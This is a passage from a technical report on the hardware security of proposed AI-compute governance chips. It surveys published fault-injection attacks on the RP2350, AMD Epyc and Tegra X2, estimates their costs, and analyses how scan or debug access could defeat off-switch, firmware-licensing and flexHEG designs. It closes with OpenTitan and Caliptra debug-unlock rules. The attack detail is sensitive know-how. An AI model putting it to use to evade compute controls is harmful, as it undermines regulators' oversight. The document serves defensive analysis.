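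Raspberry Pi said the results had made it less confident in its glitch detectors. It had also overestimated how hard it is to inject several faults reliably and how much a laser attack costs. Other designers may be making the same assumptions about chips that nobody has publicly attacked.

### What the A4 revision fixed

In July 2025 the company released a revised chip, A4. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* says that changes to the circuitry around the fuse memory stopped Cullen's attack, and a new version of the permanent start-up code fixed the three other fault attacks. The designers changed only the chip's wiring layers, so they didn't have to redo the whole design. The ion-beam attack still works on A4, but Raspberry Pi promised guidance on storing secrets in a form that is harder to recover.

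The company stopped making the original version and withdrew its remaining stock from distributors. But by then it had sold more than half a million of its own boards with the RP2350, and it couldn't rewire the chips on them. A regulator would face the same problem with accelerators already installed in data centres.

### Changing the register that overrides the fuse

Cullen's attack corrupted the setting as the chip read it from the fuses. Plin (2026), in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, attacked an A4 chip at a later point, where the chip enforces the setting. The RP2350 has a register that lets trusted software turn debugging back on while the chip is running, even if the fuses disable it. For each processor core, one bit in this register enables debugging and another extends it to protected code and data.

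Plin, an intern at the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, first had to find those bits on the chip. Transistors emit faint infrared light when they switch, and a camera can detect some of it through the back of the silicon. Plin wrote a program that repeatedly flipped chosen bits in the register and took long exposures while it ran. Plin then subtracted one image from another taken while different bits were flipping, which removed most of the light from the rest of the chip. Each comparison used 400 exposures of 100 seconds, or about 11 hours, and Plin made five.

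The images pointed to three small regions. Plin scanned 82 square micrometres of one with a laser, about 0.006% of the chip's logic area. Pulses at two spots 1.7 micrometres apart changed the two bits for one core from 0 to 1, despite lock bits that stop software from changing these settings. The lock bits were also set after the successful attacks, so software couldn't turn debugging off again until the next reset.

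For the full attack, Plin locked the chip as in the public challenge. Secure boot was on, the fuses disabled debugging, the glitch detectors were at their most sensitive setting, and the fuse memory held a 128-bit test secret. Plin fired pulses at the two spots and used only the debug port's responses to tell whether they worked. After calibration, the best run restored debug access in five seconds.

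In a negative control, Plin let the chip start normally before opening the port, and debug access alone did not reveal the secret. During start-up, the chip's firmware had blocked all access to the part of the fuse memory that holds the secret, and the block stays in place until the next reset.

Plin got around the block with a rescue reset, a feature for recovering a chip that has faulty firmware. It restarts the chip and reloads the access rules from the fuses, but doesn't run the user's firmware, which would have tightened those rules. The reloaded rules allow trusted code to read the secret. The reset also turns debugging off, so Plin repeated the laser attack and then read out the secret. The chip stays in this state after the reset, so Plin could take as long as needed.

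This is strong evidence that the attack works on the chip Plin tested, but Plin tested only one copy. Plin also used that copy to find the sensitive spots before locking it, so the experiment doesn't show how easily the calibration transfers to another. All copies share a layout, which should help, but each needs its own preparation and alignment. The preparation is destructive because the attacker has to expose the back of the silicon. The equipment cost about $250,000.

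### Why firmware could not fully repair it

Firmware can make the attack harder by blocking the debugger's access to the fuse memory, or by monitoring the debug register and resetting the chip if the value changes unexpectedly. But an attacker with debug access may be able to halt the processor before it detects the change. After a rescue reset, the firmware doesn't run, so neither defence is active.

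Engineers would probably want a similar recovery feature on a governance chip at bring-up. The safer design would make recovery mode start from the strictest access rules, or erase any secrets first, instead of depending on firmware that recovery mode skips.

The RP2350 was vulnerable because it stored eight copies of its debug setting for protection but let one register override them all. Plin concludes that redundancy has to cover the whole path from the fuse memory to the register that grants access. ORSHIN's catalogue entry *Enabling debug interface via fault injection* likewise lists redundancy, error correction in registers and hardened control registers as defences.

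The debug port could open only if several separate registers agreed. The designer would have to place them far apart, because one laser pulse can affect neighbouring circuits. The value that opens the port should also be a mixture of 1s and 0s. Plin found that pulses could clear bits across an area 53 by 25 micrometres but could set them in only two tiny spots, so a port that opened on a 0 would be a much easier target.

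### A server processor with the same problem

Voltage faults also work on much larger chips. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) used them to attack the small security processor that serves as the root of trust in AMD's Epyc server chips. Like Intel's SGX and TDX, this processor protects cloud customers' data from the company running the server. It also signs attestation reports that customers use to check whether the protection is in place, much as a governance block would sign reports for a regulator.

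When an Epyc chip starts, permanent code in the security processor loads a public key from flash memory and checks that it is AMD's. The researchers lowered the voltage during this check until the code accepted their own key, which let them run their own firmware. They needed a microcontroller costing about $30 and a flash programmer costing about $12. The attack worked on all three generations they tried, Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3.

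Each attempt took about three seconds, and after calibration one or two in a thousand succeeded. The researchers report average waits of 13.5 minutes for Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes for Zen 3. Their final success rates imply about 27 and 41 minutes, but either way the average is under an hour. The attack ran without supervision, and the microcontroller was small enough to stay inside the server.

This attack defeated a debug lock, though it didn't open a JTAG port. AMD's firmware has debugging commands that decrypt a customer's memory, and it should refuse them unless the customer has given permission. On a Zen 2 chip, the researchers installed firmware that ignored this rule.

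The researchers also extracted the secrets behind the chips' attestation keys. AMD had tied the newer Zen 3 keys to the firmware version so that customers could reject keys from versions with known flaws. But the researchers could make the chip treat their firmware as the highest possible version, and from the resulting secrets they could calculate valid keys for every version. A firmware update therefore couldn't invalidate the stolen keys. Someone could buy one Epyc chip, extract its keys, and use them to sign false reports about a different server.

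A governance scheme can limit this damage by keeping a register of which chips each owner has. A stolen identity key would then let an owner falsify reports for only one registered chip, and the regulator could stop accepting that key if it discovered the theft.

Checking AMD's public key twice would help if an attacker had to hit both checks by chance. At the Zen 3 success rate, one fault takes about 775 attempts on average. Two independent faults would take about 600,000 attempts, or 22 days of continuous trying, and three would take about 46 years. But faults are often not independent. Hextree's attack on the RP2350 needed two faults and worked fairly reliably once the team knew the timing.

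Buhren and Krachenfels also discuss a detector patented by Nvidia, in which circuits on separate power supplies monitor each other for sudden voltage changes. They consider it promising but warn that it may miss some disturbances. Moving the voltage regulator onto the chip wouldn't be enough, because electromagnetic pulses can cause faults without going through the power supply. They recommend deriving the attestation key partly from a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the firmware, so that an attacker's firmware would receive a different, useless key.

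### Larger chips and smaller transistors

The closest evidence on Nvidia hardware comes from the Tegra X2, a chip used in Tesla's driver-assistance system and Mercedes-Benz's infotainment system. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) used voltage faults to bypass the chip's entire boot security. They re-enabled a disabled bootloader, ran code with the highest privileges and extracted decryption keys. The Tegra X2 is much smaller and older than a data-centre accelerator, so applying any of these results to an H100 or its successors is an inference.

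Voltage faults seem the most likely to work on AI accelerators too. An accelerator also starts up under the control of small internal processors, and the Epyc attack shows that putting such a processor inside a large chip doesn't protect it. The attacker needs access to the right power supply and a signal for timing the fault, both of which are often available on the circuit board.

Laser attacks would probably be harder on an H100 than on the RP2350. An attacker would have about 800 square millimetres of silicon to search, compared with 1.4 square millimetres of logic on the RP2350. The H100's transistors are also much smaller, and the laser's wavelength limits how tightly an attacker can focus the beam. A pulse aimed at one bit might therefore change several neighbours and crash the chip.

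Small transistors can also weaken redundancy, because one pulse could hit several copies of a setting placed side by side. Packaging may offer less protection than it appears to, because large processors usually sit face down, with the back of the silicon under the heat spreader. An attacker who removes the cooling hardware may not need to grind through the package as Courdesses did, but would still have to keep the chip cool enough to run.

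### What an attack costs per chip

Security laboratories rate the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it on another chip. PSA Certified (2024), a scheme that evaluates the security of chips for connected devices, adds the two scores, which are higher for harder attacks. In its example of a voltage or electromagnetic fault attack, finding the attack takes an expert up to a month and scores 11 points.

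Repeating the attack on another chip adds only two points if the fault reveals a secret shared by every chip of that model, because an unskilled person can then break another chip within an hour. It adds nine if someone has to inject the fault again on each chip, which raises the total from 13 to 20. To pass the scheme's third level, a chip must resist attacks that score up to 20. Laser attacks would usually score 21 or more, so a chip could pass without resisting them. A governance chip that has to withstand attacks by a government would need a stricter standard.

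The published attacks differ widely in equipment cost and in how long the access lasts:

| Attack | Approximate equipment cost | How long the access lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic nRF52, voltage | $5, plus an oscilloscope | Permanently, after rewriting the setting |
| RP2350, power-on fault | Under $1,000 | Until the next restart |
| AMD Epyc, voltage | $42 | Until the next restart, but stolen keys keep working |
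| RP2350 A4, laser | $250,000 | Until a full reset, but a stolen secret stays stolen |

Plin's $250,000 is the price of one laboratory's equipment and may be well above the minimum. The Tom's Hardware article *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking* says leading commercial laser tools cost up to $150,000 and cheaper but effective ones as little as $10,000. It also describes plans for an open-source version at about $500. These cheaper tools might not be precise enough for Plin's attack, and they don't include the infrared camera.

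An owner can reuse the equipment, so labour matters more at scale. If an owner wanted to open 100,000 accelerators and attaching a voltage-fault circuit took a technician one hour per chip, the job would occupy about 50 technicians for a year. Their labour would cost little compared with the accelerators. If a laser attack took a day per chip, the same job would need about 274 laser stations running for a year. At Plin's equipment price, the stations would cost about $68 million, and preparing the chips would destroy some of them.

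Both estimates assume that one success per chip is enough. If the access disappeared at every restart, as on the RP2350, the owner would need to leave the fault equipment in place or make the change permanent. A small voltage circuit can stay inside a server, but a laser microscope can't. Laser attacks would therefore suit an owner who wants to steal a few identity keys or study the governance firmware, while a cheap voltage fault could be practical across a whole cluster.

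## What open test access would do to proposed governance features

Three published designs for governance functions are detailed enough to work out what an owner could do with test or debug access. One spreads thousands of small off-switches across an accelerator, one adds licensing to the firmware of existing chips, and one seals the accelerator in an enclosure with a separate monitoring processor. James Petrie wrote or co-wrote all three. Ansari notes that nobody has fabricated the off-switch design or the sealed enclosure design, so anyone assessing their weaknesses has to reason from the papers.

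### How the embedded off-switch works

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of "security blocks" into each accelerator. Each block controls a small piece of essential circuitry, such as a switch that routes data left or right.

A block gets permission to work by generating a random 128-bit number and sending it out of the chip. The owner passes the number to an authorising body, which signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and, if the licence is genuine, adds to its usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops the circuitry it controls.

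Checking signatures takes about 9,000 gates, which brings each block to just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would add about 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion transistors.

The main aim is to stop a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion from using 10,000 or more chips without permission. Petrie argues that the large number of blocks reverses the attacker's usual advantage. The defender of a computer network has to stop every attack, but with this chip the attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuitry they control.

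### Reading and writing a block's state

The main design stores no secrets on the chip, and Petrie concludes that it is "not susceptible to scanning or sidechannel attacks". This is a good argument against attacks that read data from the chip. But the allowance and the random number are ordinary stored bits, and if their cells are in a scan chain, anyone with scan access can also write them.

Petrie's threat tables cover ten kinds of attack, from reused licences to stolen signing keys, but have no entry for test or debug access. The following effects are therefore inferred from the design:

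| Stored value | What reading it gives the owner | What writing it gives the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Usage allowance | The amount of use left | Use without a licence |
| Random number | Nothing, because the block sends it out anyway | Unlimited reuse of one old licence |
| Result of the signature check | Whether the licence was genuine | Acceptance of a forged licence |
| Public key | Nothing, because it is public | Not possible, because the key is part of the wiring |

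An owner could reuse a licence because each one is tied only to a random number, not to a particular block or chip. With one genuine licence, the owner could load the matching number into every block that uses the same public key, then give that licence to all of them. Petrie relies on two random 128-bit numbers almost never matching to prevent reuse, but that doesn't help if the owner can choose the number.

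How long a forged allowance lasts depends on the size of the counter, which the paper doesn't specify. If a block performs two billion operations per second, a day's allowance is about 173 trillion operations, which fits in a 48-bit counter. Filling that counter would give the owner 39 hours of use, while filling a 64-bit counter would give 292 years. A small counter would limit how long each forged allowance lasts, but the owner could keep refilling it.

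Petrie also suggests including blocks with different designs, in case someone breaks the main one's cryptography. Some of these do store secrets, so reading their contents would help an attacker. In one variant, each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authorising body, and a licence must contain the 50 bits that the block requests. After five years, past licences could have revealed half the secret bits, leaving the owner to guess about 25 for each new licence. This would take about 34 million guesses, and Petrie adds a one-second delay to each so that they take about a year. But the delay timer is also stored state, and an owner who could override it and make a million guesses per second would need only 34 seconds.

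### Why thousands of blocks could fail together

If an attack defeats each block with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of defeating all *N* blocks in one attempt is *p*^*N*. With a *p* of 99.9% and 10,000 blocks, that chance is about one in 22,000. The owner could retry the blocks that survived, but would still have to attack thousands of separate places on every chip.

Now suppose that one test-enable signal puts all the blocks into test mode, and the owner has a probability *q* of gaining control of it. The chance of defeating every block becomes

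*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*^*N*

which is almost exactly *q* when *N* is large. The number of blocks no longer matters. Adding another 10,000 wouldn't help, and neither would mixing different designs, if they all respond to the same signal.

Petrie doesn't describe the test wiring, so the shared signal is an assumption. But it is a likely default, because all the cells in a scan chain have to shift together and a common control signal is the simplest way to do that. Petrie also expects chipmakers to add the blocks by standard procedures and to manage flaws with the techniques they use for other parts of a chip. Those techniques normally include scan testing.

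One pass through the scan chains could then fill every allowance. If each block had 1,000 scan cells and the blocks were divided among 1,000 chains, loading them all would take 10,000 clock ticks, or 0.2 milliseconds at 50 MHz. Even if the maker closed the test port, an owner might be able to force the shared signal on with a laser, as Plin did with the RP2350's debug register.

Petrie treats everything outside a security block as untrusted, including the circuits that deliver licences. Applying the same principle to test access would help. The test controller is also outside the block, so the block shouldn't automatically accept its commands.

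### Repairs and their testing costs

The simplest repair is for each block to clear its allowance, random number and signature result whenever it leaves test mode. Clearing suits an allowance better than a usage meter, because a chip with no allowance stops, whereas clearing a meter erases the record of past use. Each block should detect the mode change itself, because if the blocks relied on a shared reset line, an owner could again defeat them all by blocking it.

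Clearing the registers would make debugging harder but would not hinder factory testing, as on other chips that do this. Engineers could no longer load an allowance through scan and then watch the block run normally from that state, and a chip would need new licences after every scan test in the field.

Another repair is to give the blocks separate test controls. Suppose each block has one chain of 1,000 cells and needs 1,000 test patterns, which take 0.02 seconds at 50 MHz. A tester that sends the same patterns to every block at once finishes in that time. Testing 10,000 blocks one by one would take 200 seconds, a large share of the few minutes manufacturers will spend testing a chip. Testing them in 100 groups would take two seconds, but the owner would then have 100 controls to defeat instead of 10,000.

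Those controls also have to be separate in practice. If one JTAG instruction or one fuse sets them all, the owner only has to attack that one thing. Each group could have its own fuse, which the factory blows after testing, but the maker would then lose scan access to the blocks in returned chips.

A designer could also leave the allowance and the random number out of the scan chains. Testers would then check each block in normal operation by giving it a licence, running down the allowance and confirming that the circuitry stops. For 10,000 blocks, the factory would need 10,000 signed licences while the chip was on the tester. To get them, it would have to contact the authorising body or hold its own signing key, which a thief could use to license other chips. Fixing the random number during tests would let the factory reuse one stored licence, but an owner who reached that test mode could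 do the same.

Leaving cells out of scan also means missing more defects. Blocks covering 0.5% of the area would have about five times as many defects as the governance block considered earlier, so a self-test that caught 90% of them would miss about 26 defective chips in a cluster of 100,000. A block stuck off could make the chip useless to an honest customer, while one stuck on would do little harm because thousands of others would still enforce the licence.

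Clearing the state inside each block preserves the most testing, so it is the best place to start. It would still need testing on real chips, because a block that failed to clear would look normal in ordinary use.

### Offline licensing in firmware

The off-switch needs a new chip, but *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simpler form of licensing that might work on existing chips within a year. This is the offline licensing outlined earlier, with the allowance measured in clock cycles. The paper's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, or about six days at 2 GHz. The firmware records each licence as used so that the owner can't load it again.

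This design depends on the chip running only approved firmware. Secure boot checks the maker's signature at start-up, and rollback protection stores a minimum version number so that the owner can't reinstall older firmware that lacks the licence check. Petrie infers from a public Nvidia document that the H100 has both features.

The paper discusses eight kinds of attack, none of which involves test or debug access, and its list of useful hardware security features doesn't include a locked debug port. The most closely related passage is a short entry on disabling the halting mechanism, which says that defences "will depend on the implementation".

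An owner with processor debug access could refill the allowance in memory or skip the instruction that halts the chip. Secure boot wouldn't detect this, because it checks the firmware only before running it. Attestation could also mislead the regulator, because the chip could correctly report that it had started with approved firmware even if the owner had since changed the firmware's memory.

Petrie suggests comparing several usage meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. This would make it harder to cheat by tampering with one signal wire, but a debugger with access to all the meters could keep them consistent. Recording used licences in fuses is a stronger protection, because nobody can lower a count stored that way. However, an owner who can refill the allowance never needs to reuse a licence.

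### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already sold a GPU with a usage limit, which it later removed by accident. In February 2021 it released the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card designed to run at about half speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia said that the driver, chip and firmware checked one another to prevent anyone from removing the limit.

The following month, Nvidia published a test driver for developers that lifted the limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, saying it had included internal development code by mistake, but couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

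Petrie mentions the mining limit only to argue that offline licensing should be simpler to build, since it doesn't have to recognise particular kinds of work. But the case also shows how an internal build can defeat a usage limit without anyone breaking its cryptography, because the software came from Nvidia and the cards accepted it.

Engineers working on offline licensing would want a similar build for bring-up, with the licence check turned off. If the maker signed that build with its normal key and a copy leaked, production chips might accept it. Petrie warns that owners could exploit one vulnerable signed release "indefinitely" on chips whose stored minimum version still permits it, and a build with no licence check would be an extreme example of such a release.

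*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests putting a minimum firmware version in every licence, so that chips with older firmware stop working. This would force an update on a chip that still checks licences, but firmware that ignores licences would also ignore the minimum version. A better protection is to sign development firmware with a separate key that production chips always reject.

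The mining limiter is only one case, and it protected a sales strategy rather than a treaty. A company might handle internal builds more carefully if a leak could break the law, but the owners of governance chips would have much more to gain from a leaked build than cryptocurrency miners did.

### The flexHEG guarantee processor

The third design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), argues that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can be sure no credible effort could break them.

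*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the accelerator and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world, where it monitors the data going in and out, signs claims about the accelerator's work, and can enforce rules. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the accelerator.

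The enclosure would help block test access, because an owner couldn't connect to a JTAG port inside without breaking in. In the version Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, all data and instructions must pass through a component the guarantee processor controls. That component could also refuse debug commands sent to the accelerator.

But an enclosure can't stop an attack that uses a permitted connection. *Tamper Resistance*, a textbook chapter, describes the IBM 4758, a cryptographic processor from the early 2000s enclosed in a tamper-sensing mesh. It was the first commercial product evaluated to the US government's highest level of tamper resistance at the time. Researchers nevertheless extracted a key from a 4758 without opening the enclosure, by sending it commands that its software accepted. Petrie and Aarne mention this break.

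The guarantee processor would be the most dangerous part to expose. Unlike the main off-switch design, it holds a secret signing key, so an owner could gain from reading its state as well as writing it. Petrie and Aarne list six kinds of attack, including physical tampering to reset an operation counter, but don't mention JTAG, scan chains or chip test modes. One of their 25 design goals is to avoid disrupting "debugging workflows", by which they mean AI developers' work rather than finding faults in the chip.

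A single altered counter could affect the total in one proposed method for counting operations across a cluster. Each interlock logs the operations performed by every accelerator that contributed to its data, and attaches the log to whatever it sends. The receiver keeps the highest figure it has seen for each accelerator, which avoids counting the same work twice.

Suppose accelerator A reports 2,000 operations to accelerator B. The owner then resets A's counter, and A performs another 1,500. A reports 1,500, and B keeps the higher figure of 2,000, although the true total is 3,500. If the owner resets the counter each time before it passes 2,000, B will never record more than 2,000 for A, however much work A does.

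Opening one guarantee processor could also affect others. The accelerators encrypt the data they exchange, and each sender uses the same key for all its recipients. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that someone who compromised one recipient could use the keys stored on it to read or imitate messages from the senders.

Repairs are another difficulty. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. For security, Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody open a sealed enclosure, and they suggest including spare accelerators so that the system can keep working after a few failures. But engineers couldn't use the spares to find out why a chip failed. To do that without opening the enclosure, they would need a diagnostic connection through its wall, which the designer would have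 to keep away from the guarantee processor's keys and counters.

The quickest versions of flexHEG would reuse existing parts and inherit any test access left open in them. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for outside developers to modify. The lock-override flaw that Nvidia disclosed in March 2026 was in a network adapter's controller.

### What the wider reviews say about debug access

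Ansari's survey covers both the off-switch and flexHEG, but its only comment on debugging is the remark about performance counters already mentioned. Its summary of attacks on the off-switch follows Petrie's list and also leaves out test access.

Ansari quotes a 2024 working paper from the research organisation RAND, which warns that the H100's existing security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". RAND also calls for more research into keeping governance mechanisms secure when an adversary has the chip. The quoted passages are relevant to an owner who attacks the chip with a laser, but they don't address an owner who uses the chip's own test circuits.

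Ansari's comparison of the designs also assumes that the off-switch's blocks are independent. It lists redundancy as the off-switch's strength and the lack of a single protected boundary as its weakness. It describes a guarantee processor as easier to enclose but a single point of failure. If the off-switch's blocks shared a test signal, the off-switch would have a single point of failure too, and it would still lack a single protected boundary.

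Outside researchers would struggle to check what access current accelerators leave open. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) examines the security system that early versions of flexHEG might build on, and reports that detailed specifications are scarce. The only open-source part was the GPU's kernel module, the software that connects the GPU to the operating system. The researchers ran experiments through that module, but they could only offer reasoned guesses about how some components work that it could not reach.

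## Life-cycle states and authenticated debug unlock

The three governance designs leave test access to the chipmaker, and chipmakers already have a common way to handle it. They record the chip's life-cycle state, such as test, production or return, in fuses, and the hardware opens or closes scan and debug access to match. Some chips also allow a debug unlock, which reopens access on a locked chip after checking a password or signature.

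Accelerator makers publish little about their chips' life-cycle states. The best public documentation is for OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source designs for a root of trust, the protected block that holds a chip's identity keys and checks its firmware. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes the first design. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) describes the second, which reuses OpenTitan's life-cycle controller but handles debug differently.

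Caliptra is closer to what a governance chip would need, because it goes inside larger data-centre chips, including GPUs and other accelerators. CHIPS Alliance's main Caliptra specification (2025) lists AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia as contributors. It also says Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. The core takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre, or 0.03% of a chip the size of the H100. Caliptra doesn't count operations or check licences, so applying its debug rules to a governance function is an inference.

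### One chip from raw silicon to scrap

A fuse bit can change from 0 to 1 but not back, so a chip can't return to an earlier state. If the fuses don't match any state, both designs treat the chip as invalid and shut everything off. This is safer than the original RP2350, where a misread setting happened to mean "debug allowed".

A chip with Caliptra Subsystem starts in the raw state, with all its fuses at 0. It does nothing useful until it receives the raw-unlock token, a password shared by every chip of that design. The token moves it to a test-unlocked state, where scan and debug are fully open. Testers then look for defects and burn in the passwords for later state changes. The chip has no identity key yet, so the open scan chains can't reveal one.

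Before the chip goes to another company for packaging, the tester can put it in a test-locked state, which is as closed as the raw state. The next company needs another password to reopen it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* lists eight test-unlocked and eight test-locked states, so a maker can lock and reopen the chip several times along the supply chain.

In the manufacturing state, scan access closes and the chip receives its device secret, a random 512-bit number that it can generate itself. The chip derives its identity key from this secret, and the maker's signing equipment issues a certificate for the key. The tester also burns in hashes of the public keys that can later authorise a debug unlock. OpenTitan has no manufacturing state and accepts its secrets only after leaving the test states, either in production or in a development state that keeps debug open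 for software engineers.

In the production state, the chip does its normal work with scan and debug disabled. If it fails in service, the maker can use a password to move it to the RMA state, where engineers have full access again. The chip can never return to the production state after that. The scrap state disables everything except a small port for reading the life-cycle state.

| State | What OpenTitan opens | What Caliptra Subsystem opens |
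|---|---|---|
| Raw or test-locked | Nothing | Nothing |
| Test-unlocked | Scan, debug and direct access to stored data | Scan and debug across the whole chip |
| Development | Debug | (no such state) |
| Manufacturing | (no such state) | The chip-level debug port; a password adds processor debug and, if the maker allows it, scan outside Caliptra |
| Production (PROD) | Nothing | Nothing, until a signed unlock opens debug and, if the maker allows it, scan outside Caliptra |
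| Final production (PROD_END) | Nothing | The same as production |
| RMA | Scan, debug and direct access to stored data | Scan and debug across the whole chip |
| Scrap or invalid | Nothing | Nothing |

"Nothing" in the Caliptra column means nothing except the life-cycle controller's own port, which works in every state so that people can read the state and enter passwords.

In OpenTitan, anyone who can send the right command can scrap a chip without the owner's consent. A buyer state could reasonably regard this as an off-switch. Caliptra also requires a signal on a physical pin before it enters the scrap or RMA state. This makes remote misuse harder, unless the server's designers have connected the pin to a management controller reachable over the network.

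### Caliptra's production unlock

If an accelerator in a data centre starts giving wrong answers and its maker wants to examine it on site, someone has to drive a "debug intent" pin high before Caliptra starts, and then set a request bit. When Caliptra's hardware detects that the pin is high, it erases its working copies of the device secret before checking whether anyone has permission to debug. Even a failed attempt should therefore leave the chip without its identity key until the next cold restart.

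The chip and the debugger then exchange three messages. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for the permanent start-up code, gives their format:

| Message | Sender | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Debugger | The level of access wanted, from 1 to 8 | 8 bytes |
| Challenge | Chip | A 32-byte device identifier and a 48-byte random number | 84 bytes |
| Token | Debugger | The identifier, level and random number again, with two public keys and two signatures | 7,500 bytes |

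The debugger must sign the token with the matching private keys or ask whoever holds them to sign it. One signature uses P-384, a widely used elliptic-curve algorithm. The other uses ML-DSA-87, a newer algorithm designed to resist quantum computers, whose public key and signature account for 7,220 of the 7,500 bytes. The chip requires both signatures, so an attacker who could forge only one would fail.

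The chip first checks the message's length and the requested level. It then computes one hash over the two public keys and compares it with the stored hash for that level. Storing hashes instead of keys saves fuse memory, because eight hashes take 384 bytes while eight pairs of public keys would take about 21,500.

Each time the chip starts, the maker's own start-up code copies these hashes from the fuses into registers, then locks the registers. Caliptra reads the registers, not the fuses, during the check, so the unlock is only as trustworthy as that code and those registers, even if the fuses are correct.

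If the hash matches, the chip checks both signatures, which cover the random number, the device identifier and the level, so a token for one level can't open another. Someone who records a token can't reuse it, because the chip issues a different random number next time.

After a successful check, Caliptra switches on one of eight signals. The lowest opens the debug ports of Caliptra's processor and of a neighbouring processor that runs the maker's firmware. The maker decides what the other seven open. Firmware can also run this exchange after start-up, but only if the debug-intent pin was high when the chip left reset, so software can't start an unlock by itself.

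### Masking registers and the rest of the chip

A debug port may not be enough to diagnose a fault in the arithmetic units, so the maker may also want scan access. Caliptra provides masking registers for this, which let the surrounding chip turn on test functions that the life-cycle state would normally keep off. In simplified form, the condition for scan access outside Caliptra is:

life-cycle state allows scan OR (debug unlocked AND mask bit set)

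According to CHIPS Alliance, the test states give full scan access, but a production unlock does not. It can open scan chains outside Caliptra Subsystem, while those inside stay closed. The integrator, the company that builds Caliptra into its chip, decides which functions the mask bits control and what each unlock level means.

This flexibility is useful, but it could expose a governance function. Suppose an integrator reserves one unlock level for debugging memory controllers. The simplest wiring might use a single scan signal for everything outside Caliptra, including usage counters in the arithmetic units. An engineer with permission to debug the memory could then change the counters, even though Caliptra worked as designed. To prevent this, the integrator would have to give the counters and any cells that receive licence decisions a separate scan control that no unlock level can turn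 on.

The control registers also need protection, so only certain components may write to them. The integrator identifies one trusted component by a number wired into the chip. Setting this number to zero disables that component's special access. Setting it to all 1s, which is intended for debugging, gives every component the same access. If an integrator used all 1s at bring-up and forgot to change it, other components in the production chip could write to the registers until the start-up code locked them.

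### Protecting secrets when debug opens

OpenTitan and Caliptra are both designed on the assumption that anyone with debug access can read almost anything the chip holds, so both are meant to ensure that the chip no longer holds the real keys at that point.

OpenTitan mixes the life-cycle state into the calculation that produces its keys. If *S* is the device secret and *F* is a one-way function, then

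production key = *F*(*S*, production)

RMA key = *F*(*S*, RMA)

An engineer examining a returned chip can see the RMA key but can't use it to recover *S* or calculate the production key. This also protects owners from the maker, which controls the RMA password. According to OpenTitan, the maker can't put a chip into the RMA state and then impersonate its owner or decrypt data the owner protected with production keys. The method only works if *S* stays hidden, so the hardware uses it directly and never exposes it to software.

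Before allowing the move to RMA, OpenTitan's hardware also erases everything the owner has stored in the chip's flash memory, including code, and verifies the erasure. Owners would welcome this on a governance chip, but it could destroy a usage record. A regulator would want a final signed report before the erasure, or a copy of the usage total in fuses, which the erasure doesn't affect.

Caliptra relies more on removing the secrets. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, when Caliptra switches to debug mode, the hardware clears all device secrets and alerts the firmware. The firmware then orders a second clearing, in case a calculation in progress stored its result after the first. It may open the JTAG port only after this second clearing. Fixed dummy values replace the real secrets, and the device secret is set to all 1s by default. Turning on scan also clears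 the secrets. This approach resembles the mirror key registers described earlier, which keep the real key out of a cipher during testing.

The real secret remains in the fuses, and the chip reloads it after a cold restart. CHIPS Alliance therefore requires the surrounding chip to block all access to Caliptra's fuses while JTAG is open in production.

Caliptra also mixes the debug state into the keys it derives for its firmware, and records that state in the certificate for those keys. The certificate carries one flag if debug is open and another if the chip is still in the manufacturing state. A regulator's server could reject reports from any chip whose certificate carries either flag.

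These measures protect the identity key well, but they do much less for a usage counter or a licence allowance, which an owner would want to change rather than read. If a chip keeps its usage total in flash memory, an owner who obtains a debug unlock for a genuine fault could lower the total during the session and then restart the chip. The chip would reload its real secret, start approved firmware, and sign the false total with a certificate showing that debug is closed, because Caliptra's certificate describes only the chip's current state.

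A governance chip could close this gap by burning a fuse at every unlock and reporting the number of unlocks. The regulator would then know to distrust the count, or could require an inspection. Keeping the total in fuses would also help.

The RMA state poses a similar problem because the processor still runs in it. An owner who obtained the RMA password could keep using the accelerator with every debug function open. The chip could no longer sign valid reports, so a regulator that expected regular location or usage reports would notice that they had stopped. Offline licensing needs no regular reports, so the chip itself would have to block full-speed work in the RMA state.

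### Whether to allow debug in production

OpenTitan doesn't allow any debug unlock in production. Its designers say a safe version would need a fresh challenge for each unlock and limits on how long each session lasts and how many restarts it can span. The chip would therefore need a locked timer and a permanent record of how often it had restarted. They also object that someone with debug access can take over the chip without its processor detecting it, which makes the feature "too dangerous a functionality to exist in PROD".

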